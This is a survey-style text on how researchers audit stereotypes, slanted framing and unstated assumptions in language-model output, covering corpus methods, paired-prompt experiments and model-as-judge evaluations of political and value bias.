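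## Studies of evaluative wording and naturalized assumptions in model text

Counting presuppositions misses the evaluation that a model expresses through ordinary word choice and grammar. Researchers have often studied this by having a model write about different groups of people and comparing the results. Two early examples, from 2023, tested models that are now obsolete. Their figures are of historical interest, but auditors can still use both designs.

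### Favourable words that carry stereotypes

Linguists call a category marked when speakers mention it explicitly, and unmarked when they treat it as the default. US texts, for example, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used this idea to look for stereotypes. They collected 2,700 short self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five ethnic groups and three genders, and each model wrote 90 descriptions for each combination.

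The researchers then used weighted log-odds to find the words that set each group apart from the unmarked groups, white people and men. A word counted as typical of Black women only if it distinguished their descriptions from those of both white people and men. Typical words included "strength", "resilience" and "crown" for Black women; "petite", "delicate" and "silky" for Asian women; and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women.

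None of the typical words was negative. A sentiment analyser, which scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93, so an audit based on sentiment would have found nothing wrong.

Such an audit misses the stereotype that the word "resilient" can carry. The word is a compliment, but people need resilience only when something has gone wrong. If a model regularly calls Black women resilient and seldom says so of white men, its text presents hardship as a normal part of Black women's lives. The word also draws attention to how well a person copes rather than to what caused the hardship. Cheng and colleagues connect it to the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman", which other researchers have linked to psychological distress and poor health. No single description has to be false or insulting, because the stereotype lies in how much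 more often the model uses the word for one group than for another.

A ready-made list of stereotypes worked little better than sentiment scores. Measured against the list, the models' descriptions of Black and white people contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompt. But the models used only the list's favourable words, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used the words listed as stereotypes of Black people more often for white people than for Black people.

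The method tested each word separately at the 5 percent level, and the words it identified for white people include "or", "could" and "be", which are probably false positives. Two other statistical methods picked out many of the same words, which makes the main findings more credible. Every prompt also named the group, and asking a model to imagine being an Asian woman encourages it to write about being one. Stories about the same 15 groups again featured "martial arts" for Asian characters and words such as "determined" for women of colour, but those prompts named the group too. Neither test shows how the models would describe a Black woman whose ethnicity was incidental to the task.

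### Gendered reference letters

Reference letters are a more realistic test, because people ask chatbots for help with them. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies by swapping names and gendered words, then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, for a letter based on each version. They got 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Given two versions of the same biography, ChatGPT described the man as "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind" and the woman as "able to collaborate well with others".

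A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic (about leading, achieving or asserting oneself) or communal (about warmth and helping others). A second classifier labelled sentences as positive or not, and a third labelled them as formal or not. The table gives the t statistics for the difference between men's and women's letters. Values above zero mean that men's letters scored higher.

| | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
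|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences | 10.47 | 8.42 |
| Positive sentences | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Formal sentences | 1.48 | 3.04 |

The t statistics of 1.47 and 1.48 are not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result for agency is by far the clearest, but a t statistic grows with the number of letters even if the gap between men and women stays the same. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about women, 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. A reader could not detect it in one letter, though it could matter across thousands of applications. ChatGPT also wrote the examples used to train the agency classifier, so the labels partly reflect what ChatGPT produces as agentic language.

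Wan and colleagues also argue that the models amplified the bias in details they invented. In women's letters, sentences that the biography did not support were less agentic than the letter as a whole. For men's letters, the researchers tested only whether such sentences were more agentic, and the p-value was 1.00. A one-sided p-value that high means that the unsupported sentences in men's letters were less agentic too. The test therefore doesn't show that the gap between men and women widened in the invented material.

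*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 benchmark by Wan and Kai-Wei Chang in which even the largest models used more agentic wording for some groups than for others, and prompt instructions did not reliably correct the imbalance.

Agentic wording in job advertisements can also affect how models score candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acted as recruiters and scored candidates from 1 to 10. Women averaged 7.53 for jobs advertised in communal language and 6.72 for jobs advertised in agentic language. The drop for men, from 7.11 to 6.85, was not statistically significant.

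### Grammar that leaves out the actor

Grammar also affects how much agency people appear to have in a text. "The council evicted the tenants" includes the actor. The passive "The tenants were evicted" leaves the council out, and so does "the eviction of the tenants", which uses a nominalization (a noun made from a verb or an adjective). Critical discourse analysts look for both constructions because writers can use them to avoid assigning responsibility.

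Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured how often models use these and 64 other features. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human texts, ranging from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They compared each model's continuation with the human author's. The main corpus contains 8,290 texts. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, with invented examples. Cohen's d is the size of a difference in standard deviations.

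| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The city cut red tape, encouraging builders. | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | That rents rose is no surprise. | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalization | the eviction of tenants | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | safe and affordable homes | 1.9 times | 0.81 |
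| Agentless passive | The tenants were evicted. | about half | not given here |

GPT-4o uses fewer passives than people do, but its higher rate of nominalizations suggests that it may not omit actors less often. Other features in the table can also carry unstated content. "That rents rose is no surprise" presupposes that rents rose, and a phrase like "encouraging builders" can imply cause and effect without a word like "because". These figures only show where to look, because a count of nominalizations includes both words like "pollution", which may leave out a responsible actor, and words like "robustness", which have no actor to leave out.

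Research papers about AI in universities show a similar pattern. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) counted 800 passives in such papers, 780 of them without an agent, and 1,152 nominalizations connected with responsibility. Most English passives lack an agent, and the paper gives more weight to the nominalizations. For example, "governance is needed" sounds responsible but doesn't specify who should govern, pay or enforce. The counts come from rough search rules, and the study covers papers about AI rather than model output. An auditor could still run the same searches on chatbot answers.

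Reinhart and colleagues traced the models' habits to the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The base versions of Llama 3, which only continue text, used most features about as often as people do, but the versions that Meta had trained further to follow instructions differed much more. This may explain a conflicting result in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), which included LLaMA 65B, a base model from 2023. In that study, human journalists differed from one another more than from a model, and participial modifiers were not especially typical of model text.

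Models also carry these habits into texts they are asked to edit. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked to make minimal edits raised the frequency of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut that of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. Many adjectives are evaluative, so a model may add judgments to a text whose author wanted only corrections.

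Models may also obscure who made a claim. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models often remove references when asked to improve scientific writing. Without its reference, a named researcher's finding becomes an unattributed statement.

To interpret any of these differences, an auditor has to know how much human writing varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the gap between model and human text by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) provides a ready-made corpus for comparing models. Its English part contains 27 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 and matches the genres of an existing corpus of human English.

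### Semantic prosody in translation

Direct tests of semantic prosody in model output appear to be rare. One concerns the Chinese passive marker "bei", which writers use mainly for unwelcome events. In fiction, 66 percent of "bei" passives have negative collocates, whereas English passives are mostly neutral. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) found that three translation models tended to turn English passives into "bei" passives even when the content was neutral or pleasant. Google Translate and ChatGPT also used "bei" to translate "I was praised by my teacher", making the praise sound unwelcome.

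The researchers selected 900 sentence pairs from human translations of fiction and trained the models on three-quarters of them. Afterwards the models used "bei" more accurately in a test on 124 other pairs. An unfavourable tone may therefore be a translation error rather than a sign of an attitude. An auditor who works in several languages needs someone who knows the prosody of each, because a literal translation of the model's answer into English would hide the tone.

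### Counting missing alternatives

Naturalized assumptions are harder to search for than passives, because often the only sign of one is that no alternative appears in the text. If the analyst can name an alternative, a program can at least count how often it is mentioned.

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts about the war in Ukraine. They gave four models English-language news and other material and asked them to predict prices on 111 prediction markets. They then searched 444 of the models' explanations, about 159,000 words in all, for statements about possible outcomes.

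| Scenario | Times considered |
|---|---|
| If Russia succeeds | 60 |
| If Russia fails | 2 |
| If Ukraine succeeds | 0 |
| If Ukraine fails | 5 |

The zero is striking, but it is partly due to the questions. Most of the markets were about control of territory, typically whether Russia would capture a particular city by a particular date, so Ukrainian success was the same as Russian failure. Combining the equivalent rows still gives 65 mentions of Russian success or Ukrainian failure and 2 of the opposite, even though only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes". However, 37 of the 60 mentions of Russian success came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

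Khandoga and colleagues attribute the slant mainly to the news articles. With only basic market data, three models without knowledge of the outcomes put the chance of capture an average of 2.0 percentage points above the market's estimate in forecasts seven days ahead. Adding the English-language material raised the gap to 3.4 points, and adding Ukrainian military sources lowered it to 3.2. The researchers analysed wording only in the explanations based on English sources, so they did not test whether Ukrainian sources would have changed the wording as well as the forecasts. They could test this by repeating the word counts for the other conditions and for questions about whether Ukraine will hold a city.

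### A close reading of stories about women

Close reading can uncover missing alternatives that nobody thought to search for. For *Dismantling the Discursive Representation of Women in AI-Generated Life-Changing Narratives*, Sudajit-apa (2025) read 40 articles by ChatGPT-3.5, totaling 26,273 words. She based the prompts on real articles from *Cosmopolitan*, *Glamour*, *Women's Health* and *Diversity Woman*. One prompt mentioned the actress Angela Bassett's "life struggles" and asked for an article about her that included an interview.

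Sudajit-apa listed the most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives and then read them in concordances. She used a grammatical theory that distinguishes material processes, in which someone does something, from relational processes, in which someone is or has something. The relational verbs "be" and "have" made up 2.44 percent of all words. The most frequent material verbs, "create", "empower" and "share", made up 0.93 percent, and their objects were usually abstract, as in "we create a tapestry of resilience". Nominalizations such as "empowerment", "commitment" and "success" were also common. She concluded that the articles praise women as leaders without showing what they do.

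She also found that the articles divide women into strong ones who inspire and weaker ones who need inspiration. Men have no part in this division. The words "man" and "men" never occur, and "male" occurs three times, in phrases such as "male-dominated".

The absence of men is the more convincing finding, because it needs little interpretation and holds for all 40 articles. The evidence for missing actions is weaker, because "be" and "have" are among the most common verbs in almost any English text. Sudajit-apa also considered only words that made up at least 0.15 percent of the corpus, or about 39 occurrences. Concrete verbs such as "sued", "hired" and "trained" could each fall below that limit but together outnumber "create".

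The study also does not show that the style has to do with women. Reinhart and colleagues found many nominalizations in GPT-4o's writing on all kinds of subjects, and ChatGPT-3.5 may also have used many. The 40 magazine articles behind the prompts were an obvious reference corpus, but Sudajit-apa, who describes her analysis as exploratory, did not compare ChatGPT's texts with them.

### From a pattern to an assumption

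The stories about women can also show how an analyst gets from a pattern to a claim about what a text takes for granted.

1. Record the pattern and how many texts contain it. Here, women gain strength from inner change and from other women, and men are absent.
2. Find sentences that make sense only if the reader supplies something. "By sharing our stories, we empower others" works only if hearing a story gives people power they previously lacked.
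3. Write the assumption as a sentence that someone could dispute, such as "Women overcome disadvantage through inner strength and the example of other women."
4. List what a writer who disagreed would probably mention. This might include employment law, childcare, money, or a husband who does half the housework.
5. Search every text for those alternatives and report the exceptions. In one of the 40 articles, a woman runs for state office because she wants a part in decisions. Another concerns a business that connects families with nannies.
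6. Consider other explanations, including the genre, the wording of the prompt and the model's general habits.

The last step calls for an experiment. Suppose an auditor requests 50 articles about invented people in each of four conditions, changing the person's gender and the type of magazine separately. Coders who don't know the purpose of the study count the articles in which the turning point is a change of attitude. These results are invented:

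| | For a women's magazine | For a men's magazine |
|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 40 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| About a man | 37 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

Changing the magazine lowers the count by 18, while changing the person lowers it by 3. This would mean that the model's text depends more on associations with women's magazines than on associations with women. If all four counts were around 40, the assumption would apply to success stories in general, and the auditor would need human-written articles to find out whether it is more common in the model's text. The auditor could also remove "life struggles" from the prompt, since including those words amounts to requesting a story about overcoming something.

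Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give a real example of such a swap. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity and, in the same words, Islam. The answer about Christianity attributed a long list of harms to the religion, its teachings and its institutions. The answer about Islam included a refusal to make a "blanket attack" and attributed harms to extremist movements, particular laws and patriarchal interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the model treats Christianity as responsible for what its followers do and separates Islam from its followers. A single pair, chosen as an illustration, can't establish how often this happens.

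Some assumptions don't involve a group that an auditor can swap for another. To test whether a model treats home ownership as the goal of housing policy, the auditor could change the place instead. If answers about Vienna discuss public housing and answers about an unnamed city do not, the model's default is a city without much public housing. In the terms of *Marked Personas*, cities with a lot of public housing are marked.

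### Text without an ordinary author

Critical discourse analysts usually interpret a text by asking who wrote it, for whom and with what interests. In *The rise of large language models* (2024), Gillings, Kohn and Mautner argue that model output disrupts this procedure. In their example, a study of how newspapers represent poverty, the analyst knows each paper's politics, can separate news reports from editorials, and can often identify the writer and the owner. This helps explain why papers write about poverty differently. They compare a newspaper corpus to labelled items in a storage cupboard and model output to something from a food blender, because nobody can trace a given sentence back to the many people who wrote the training data.

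Gillings and colleagues suggest that analysts study model text as its own type of discourse, neither fully natural nor fully artificial, and broaden their view of context to include the prompt, the training data, the algorithms and the company's fine-tuning. On this view, an analyst can describe the assumptions in a model's text and study the text's effects on society, but cannot attribute those assumptions to a social group or infer whose interests they serve as they could with a known author.

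The comparison with a blender fits base models better than chatbots. An AI company shapes its chatbot through fine-tuning and system prompts, much as a newspaper's owner may shape its editorial policy. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models write differently from base models. These differences result from a company's decisions, even if nobody there intended them. Auditors can hold the company responsible for a default assumption in its chatbot's text without claiming that anyone at the company believes it.

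### Do models favour the mainstream?

Gillings and colleagues also expect models to make language more uniform and strengthen dominant views. A model learns which words are likely to follow others, so it is more likely to reproduce common patterns than unusual ones. Privileged groups have written more of the available text, and new models increasingly train on the output of older ones, which could reinforce the effect. They cite a 2023 study by Mohammad Atari and colleagues in which ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey most resembled those of people in the United States. The paper by Gillings and colleagues is conceptual, and they describe some of their comments as speculative.

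Evidence that writing style is becoming more uniform has since grown. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. In 87 percent of cases, the original and polished versions had a similarity score above 0.95.

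Two versions of a text can have a high similarity score and still differ in their unstated values. "Rent control failed, so the city needs a new plan" and "After the failure of rent control, the city needs a new plan" would probably get a very high score, although the first asserts the failure and the second presupposes it. An analyst would have to compare the assumptions in the two versions directly.

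Simple averaging also can't account for how chatbots write. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did and included it in 23 percent of its texts, which is far from mainstream English. Scientific American reports that each chatbot even has its own idiolect, a distinctive set of language habits. Other features are closer to the average. In *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, Stewart, Windsor and Casal (2025) compared medical and financial advice from ChatGPT and from human experts. They found broadly the same common verb patterns in both, though ChatGPT relied slightly more on the most frequent ones.

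A model's style can be uniform without being typical of human writing, and the same may be true of its values. A model could repeat one view in nearly every answer because most of its training data expressed that view, or because the company rewarded that view during training. An auditor who assumes that models reproduce majority opinion could overlook the company's influence. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, where both are available, would help to distinguish these causes.

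### The cherry-picking objection

Critics have long complained that critical discourse analysts find the ideology they expect to find. An analyst who chooses a few passages that fit a theory, and then interprets them by that theory, will almost certainly confirm it. The applied linguist Henry Widdowson argued in the 1990s that the whole approach rests on conceptual confusions. Michael Stubbs, who was more sympathetic, also raised the problem in *Whorf's Children* (1997), which refers to major unresolved criticisms of the field's data and theory.

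This objection applies especially to claims about missing alternatives, because every text leaves out nearly everything. Sudajit-apa reads the absence of men as a sign that the articles confine women's influence to other women. If men had appeared as mentors, another analyst could have read the articles as making women dependent on men. The objection also applies to word lists. Cheng and colleagues treat "petite" as a stereotype, but they also criticize apparent attempts to counter stereotypes, such as GPT-3.5's use of "independent" only for women. Each reading is plausible, but together they leave the model few acceptable ways to describe a woman. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between groups, which would have found no words typical of any one group if the models had described all groups alike.

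The usual reply is that corpus methods limit cherry-picking. An analyst who reads every occurrence of a word, or a random sample, also has to account for the lines that don't fit. Comparison with a reference corpus can also show that a pattern that looks suspicious is ordinary English. In 2000, Widdowson criticized attempts to repair critical discourse analysis with corpus data. Stubbs (2001), in *Texts, corpora and problems of interpretation*, defended the use of corpora but acknowledged that Widdowson had raised important points about interpreting texts.

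The reply works for the choice of passages, but someone still decides which words to look up, which corpus to compare them with and what the pattern means. When Baker and Levon studied how the British press represents different types of masculinity, they asked whether a larger corpus necessarily guards against cherry-picking. They worked independently, Baker with corpus methods on about 44 million words and Levon with a qualitative analysis. Comparing independent analyses, like measuring agreement between coders, can show how far a conclusion depends on the analyst.

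Model text makes cherry-picking easier, because a critic can rerun a prompt until the chatbot produces something damning, then publish only that answer. An auditor can guard against this by writing down the prompts, the suspected assumption and the result that would count against it before generating any text. For the stories about women, the auditor might commit to dropping the claim if stories about men relied on inner strength just as often. Researchers who study newspapers can rarely make such a commitment credible, because the articles already exist and the researchers may have read them.

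## Audits in which a model judges the values in model text

An analyst can closely read a few hundred answers, but a company may want to audit hundreds of thousands, so large audits often use a language model as the judge. The results depend on whether the model can detect unstated assumptions in a text, and few auditors have tested this thoroughly.

### Building a judge

The auditor starts with a rubric, the judge's equivalent of a coding guide. "Is this answer biased?" is a poor rubric item because it doesn't define bias. A better item for the housing example would be "Does the answer treat the failure of rent control as a fact, without giving evidence or attributing the view to anyone?" Items can also be too broad. Poungpeth and colleagues, for example, used a category for appeals to logic that included ordinary reasoning.

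The auditor then puts the rubric and the text under study into a prompt, and usually asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Asking for the exact words that support the verdict also helps, because a person can check a quotation in seconds. The verdict may be a label, such as "yes" or "no", or a score. Some auditors also use the judge's confidence. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so if the options are A, B and C, the auditor can record the probability of C instead of only the letter the model prints.

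Running the judge twice on the same texts shows how stable its verdicts are. If the judge compares two answers, the auditor should also swap their order, because the judge may favour whichever comes first. Rewording the rubric and running the judge again is a harder test. A judge that passes all these tests is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake every time.

The auditor also compares a sample of the judge's verdicts with people's. If the assumption being audited is rare, the auditor should sample flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 5,000 answers as containing the assumption. A simple random sample of 100 answers would include only about one flagged answer. If people confirm all 50 flags but also find the assumption in 2 of 200 unflagged answers, the judge has probably missed it in about 1 percent of the 4,950 unflagged answers, or about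 50. Its recall, the share of answers with the assumption that it flagged, is then only about 50 percent, even though about 99 percent of its verdicts were correct.

People should label the sample before they see the judge's verdicts, because agreeing with a plausible list of values is easier than thinking of what is missing from it.

### Closed rubrics and open extraction

With a closed rubric, the auditor fixes the categories in advance. *ABench* (2026), a benchmark for testing models on values, has an unusually long list of 158 categories. Its developers started from 16 core values, including freedom, security, harmony and development, and derived the list from official frameworks and sociological literature. A closed list makes counts easy to compare, but the judge cannot report an assumption that nobody listed. The list also reflects the views of the people who compiled it. Because *ABench*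 treats development as a core value, an answer that took economic growth for granted as a goal would probably look well aligned rather than slanted.

With open extraction, the judge names the values or assumptions itself, so it may find some that the auditor did not think of. Its output is harder to check because two accurate lists can use different words, and someone has to decide whether "home ownership" and "financial security" are the same value. There is also no complete list to compare the output with.

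### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used open extraction on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had a Claude model select the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than plain fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the chatbot had expressed in each conversation, naming each value in one to four words. To protect users' privacy, no person read these conversations, and the researchers discarded values that appeared in only one or a few of them.

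In their prompt, Huang and colleagues told the judge to include values that the chatbot stated explicitly, demonstrated through its choices and framing, or implied by redirecting a request. In one of their examples, a user complains that their role at work is a poor match. A chatbot that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", even if it never uses the phrase.

The judge found 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent), transparency (17.4 percent), clarity (16.6 percent) and thoroughness (14.3 percent). The researchers used a second prompt to find only the values the chatbot had stated outright. Intellectual honesty (2.6 percent), harm prevention (0.9 percent) and epistemic humility (0.8 percent) were prominent among these. The much lower percentages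 suggest that most of the values in the main results were implicit.

Few of these implicit values are the kind that an audit for naturalized assumptions looks for. The researchers illustrated the method on two public chatbot conversations. In one, a user wanted shorter product titles, and the judge listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. These are uncontroversial qualities of good service. A label of up to four words works well for naming a virtue, and the prompt did not ask for claims about the world, such as "rent control failed".

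The other example comes closer. When a user asked for proof that Islam forbids currency trading, the chatbot set out both sides and recommended consulting a qualified scholar. The judge's list included "deference to expertise", which is a contestable view about who should settle religious questions.

Six people reviewed the judge's output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and the output matched their judgement in 79 of them (98.8 percent). The reviewers had to think of the values they would have listed, then check that the output covered them and that the judge's reasoning made sense. This is a looser test than labelling the conversations blind. Huang and colleagues also did not measure agreement between the reviewers, a limitation they acknowledge. This result is good evidence that the judge seldom invents values, but weaker evidence that it finds them all.

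The reviewers also struggled to separate the chatbot's values from the values expressed in texts it wrote on request. For example, a prayer may express religious devotion only because the user asked for a prayer. The same problem affects the counts of presuppositions in ChatGPT's imitations of politicians.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used a fixed list of values instead of an open one. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339, and Claude marked each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four main axes, such as warmth versus rigour. Together these account for 15 percent of the variation between conversations. The differences between models are small, and every reported average is within 0.24 standard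 deviations of the overall mean.

The closed list let Anthropic compare languages directly. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. But these axes describe the manner of an answer more than its view of the subject. For example, a chatbot could take for granted that rent control fails, whether its tone was warm or rigorous.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge in this study and one of the three models studied. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the results largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the match is not an independent check. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

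In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude read samples of conversations and answer fixed questions written by outside partner organizations, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A linguist with similar access could ask directly whether the conversations contain contestable presuppositions.

### OpenAI's five axes of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a closed rubric. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 US political and cultural topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model, then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five axes.

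| Axis | What counts as bias | Can it reach unstated content? |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes | Yes, through loaded wording |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's stance and reinforcing its framing | Yes, when the answer builds on the user's assumptions |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Mostly explicit statements |
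| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one legitimate perspective or omitting others | Yes, through selection and omission |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | No |

User invalidation and user escalation both concern how the chatbot treats the user's view, so neither applies if someone asks a neutral question about housing and the chatbot refers to "the failure of rent control". The grader would have to notice the phrase as a sign of asymmetric coverage, or treat it as a personal opinion even though the answer never asserts that rent control failed.

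OpenAI's "user escalation" category covers responses that accept the premise of a loaded question. One of OpenAI's questions, why the media is "so opposed to women having kids young", presupposes that the media is opposed to it. OpenAI classes this version of the question as "conservative neutral", so even its milder questions can contain contestable presuppositions.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little bias, and strongly charged liberal questions produced the most. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

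OpenAI used those reference answers to check the grader during development but doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human raters. This matters most for the estimate that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. A low figure is unsurprising, since most conversations have nothing to do with politics. But if the grader missed bias in just one of every 1,000 responses, the true rate would be at least ten times the estimate.

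### Anthropic's paired prompts

A judge can also compare two answers instead of grading each one alone. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair were requests for the same kind of text, such as an essay or a funny story, from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model helped both sides equally, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether it refused.

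The share of even-handed pairs was 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic later reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because so many scores are close to 100, the test no longer distinguishes well between the better models.

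For arguments and opinions, the judge model in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* compares the evidence on each side and how persuasive the writing is, including its emotional resonance and rhetorical devices. It chooses A if the first answer is better, B if the second is better, or C if they are similarly helpful. A pair of answers counts as even-handed if the judge gives C a probability above 0.5.

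The item that compares two answers can detect one-sided coverage and loaded wording, but wording counts only if it makes one answer noticeably better than the other. The item on opposing perspectives scores explicit caveats and counterarguments, often signalled by words such as "however" and "although". The item on refusals scores whether the model engages with the request. Anthropic acknowledges that a stricter measure would fail more models and describes its criteria as a compromise.

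Like other comparisons of matched prompts, this one also misses any assumption that both answers share.

To test Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, the researchers had GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 grade answers to 250 of the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed on only 85 percent. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1. A kappa of 0.55 at 92 percent agreement implies that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would agree on about 82 percent of pairs by chance, because both call most pairs even-handed.

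Anthropic notes this imbalance and considers the comparison with human agreement a better guide. But that comparison shows only that models agree with one another more than people do, which does not make their judgments correct.

The judges differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even when one answer only observed that the issue was complex, or when one side received a clearly more persuasive argument. Claude rated these pairs as uneven. Depth and persuasiveness are the parts of the rubric closest to unstated content, so the overall agreement rate probably overstates how well judges agree about unstated content.

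*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of A, B or C grading to text in 16 languages. Eleven models wrote passages for and against positions on 14 topics. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs and marked 14.5 percent as uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and the asymmetry ran in the same direction in all 11 models.

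Three judge models from different developers graded these pairs and rated between 85.9 and 97.2 percent of them even-handed, so the strictest judge found uneven treatment about five times as often as the most lenient. All three agreed on which topics were worst and on the direction of the slant, which makes those findings more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Implicit assumptions in code

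Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, applied open extraction to computer code. When someone asks a model for a login system, the model has to choose a way to store passwords, and the user may never learn what it chose. Wu counts such a choice as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

- The request does not state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently.

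Similar conditions would apply to the housing answer. The user did not mention ownership, the answer treats ownership as the goal, and an answer about secure renting would also have met the request.

Wu prompts the extractor to list every decision that the request did not require and to name a realistic alternative for each. In 180 pieces of model-written code, GPT-4o found 676 assumptions, a mean of 3.8 per piece. Two experienced developers independently checked 111 assumptions from 30 of the tasks. They agreed on whether 110 of them were valid (kappa 0.66) and eventually removed two.

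GPT-4o's corrected list became the reference for testing other extractors. The table gives F1 scores under a lenient and a strict rule. Under the lenient rule, an item only has to match the category of a listed assumption. Under the strict rule, it also has to describe the same decision.

| Extractor | F1, lenient | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
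| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Qwen 32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Comments in the code only | 0.225 | 0.079 |

The models often detected that the code contained a decision without identifying which one. The strict scores are approximate because a program compared the descriptions, and it matched human judgement on only 24 of 30 test pairs. Prose is probably even harder to audit, because it has no equivalent to changing one choice in the code and running it to see whether the result differs.

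GPT-4o had an advantage because it wrote the reference list, so Wu treats the other models' scores as the main evidence. The developers also checked only items already on the list. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption, the list probably lacks it, and a better extractor that found it would lose points.

### Weaknesses on contested questions

Model judges can do well on a concrete question. Sathyanathan and colleagues, for example, asked theirs whether an answer agreed with a given claim. Identifying values and slant is harder, and the results depend more on how the auditor sets up the judge.

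The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. In preliminary tests on 30 tasks, Wu's final prompt had an F1 score of 0.59. A prompt that simply asked for a list of assumptions scored 0.41, and one that asked for the questions a programmer should have raised before starting scored 0.37. An auditor who tried only one of the weaker prompts might have greatly underestimated the model's ability at the task.

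Anthropic counted an answer as acknowledging opposing perspectives if its judge model gave that verdict a probability of at least 0.5. The researchers had to lower this threshold to 0.1 to make the judge's results agree with GPT-5's. A published figure such as Opus 4.1's 46 percent on this measure therefore also depends on a threshold that few readers will notice.

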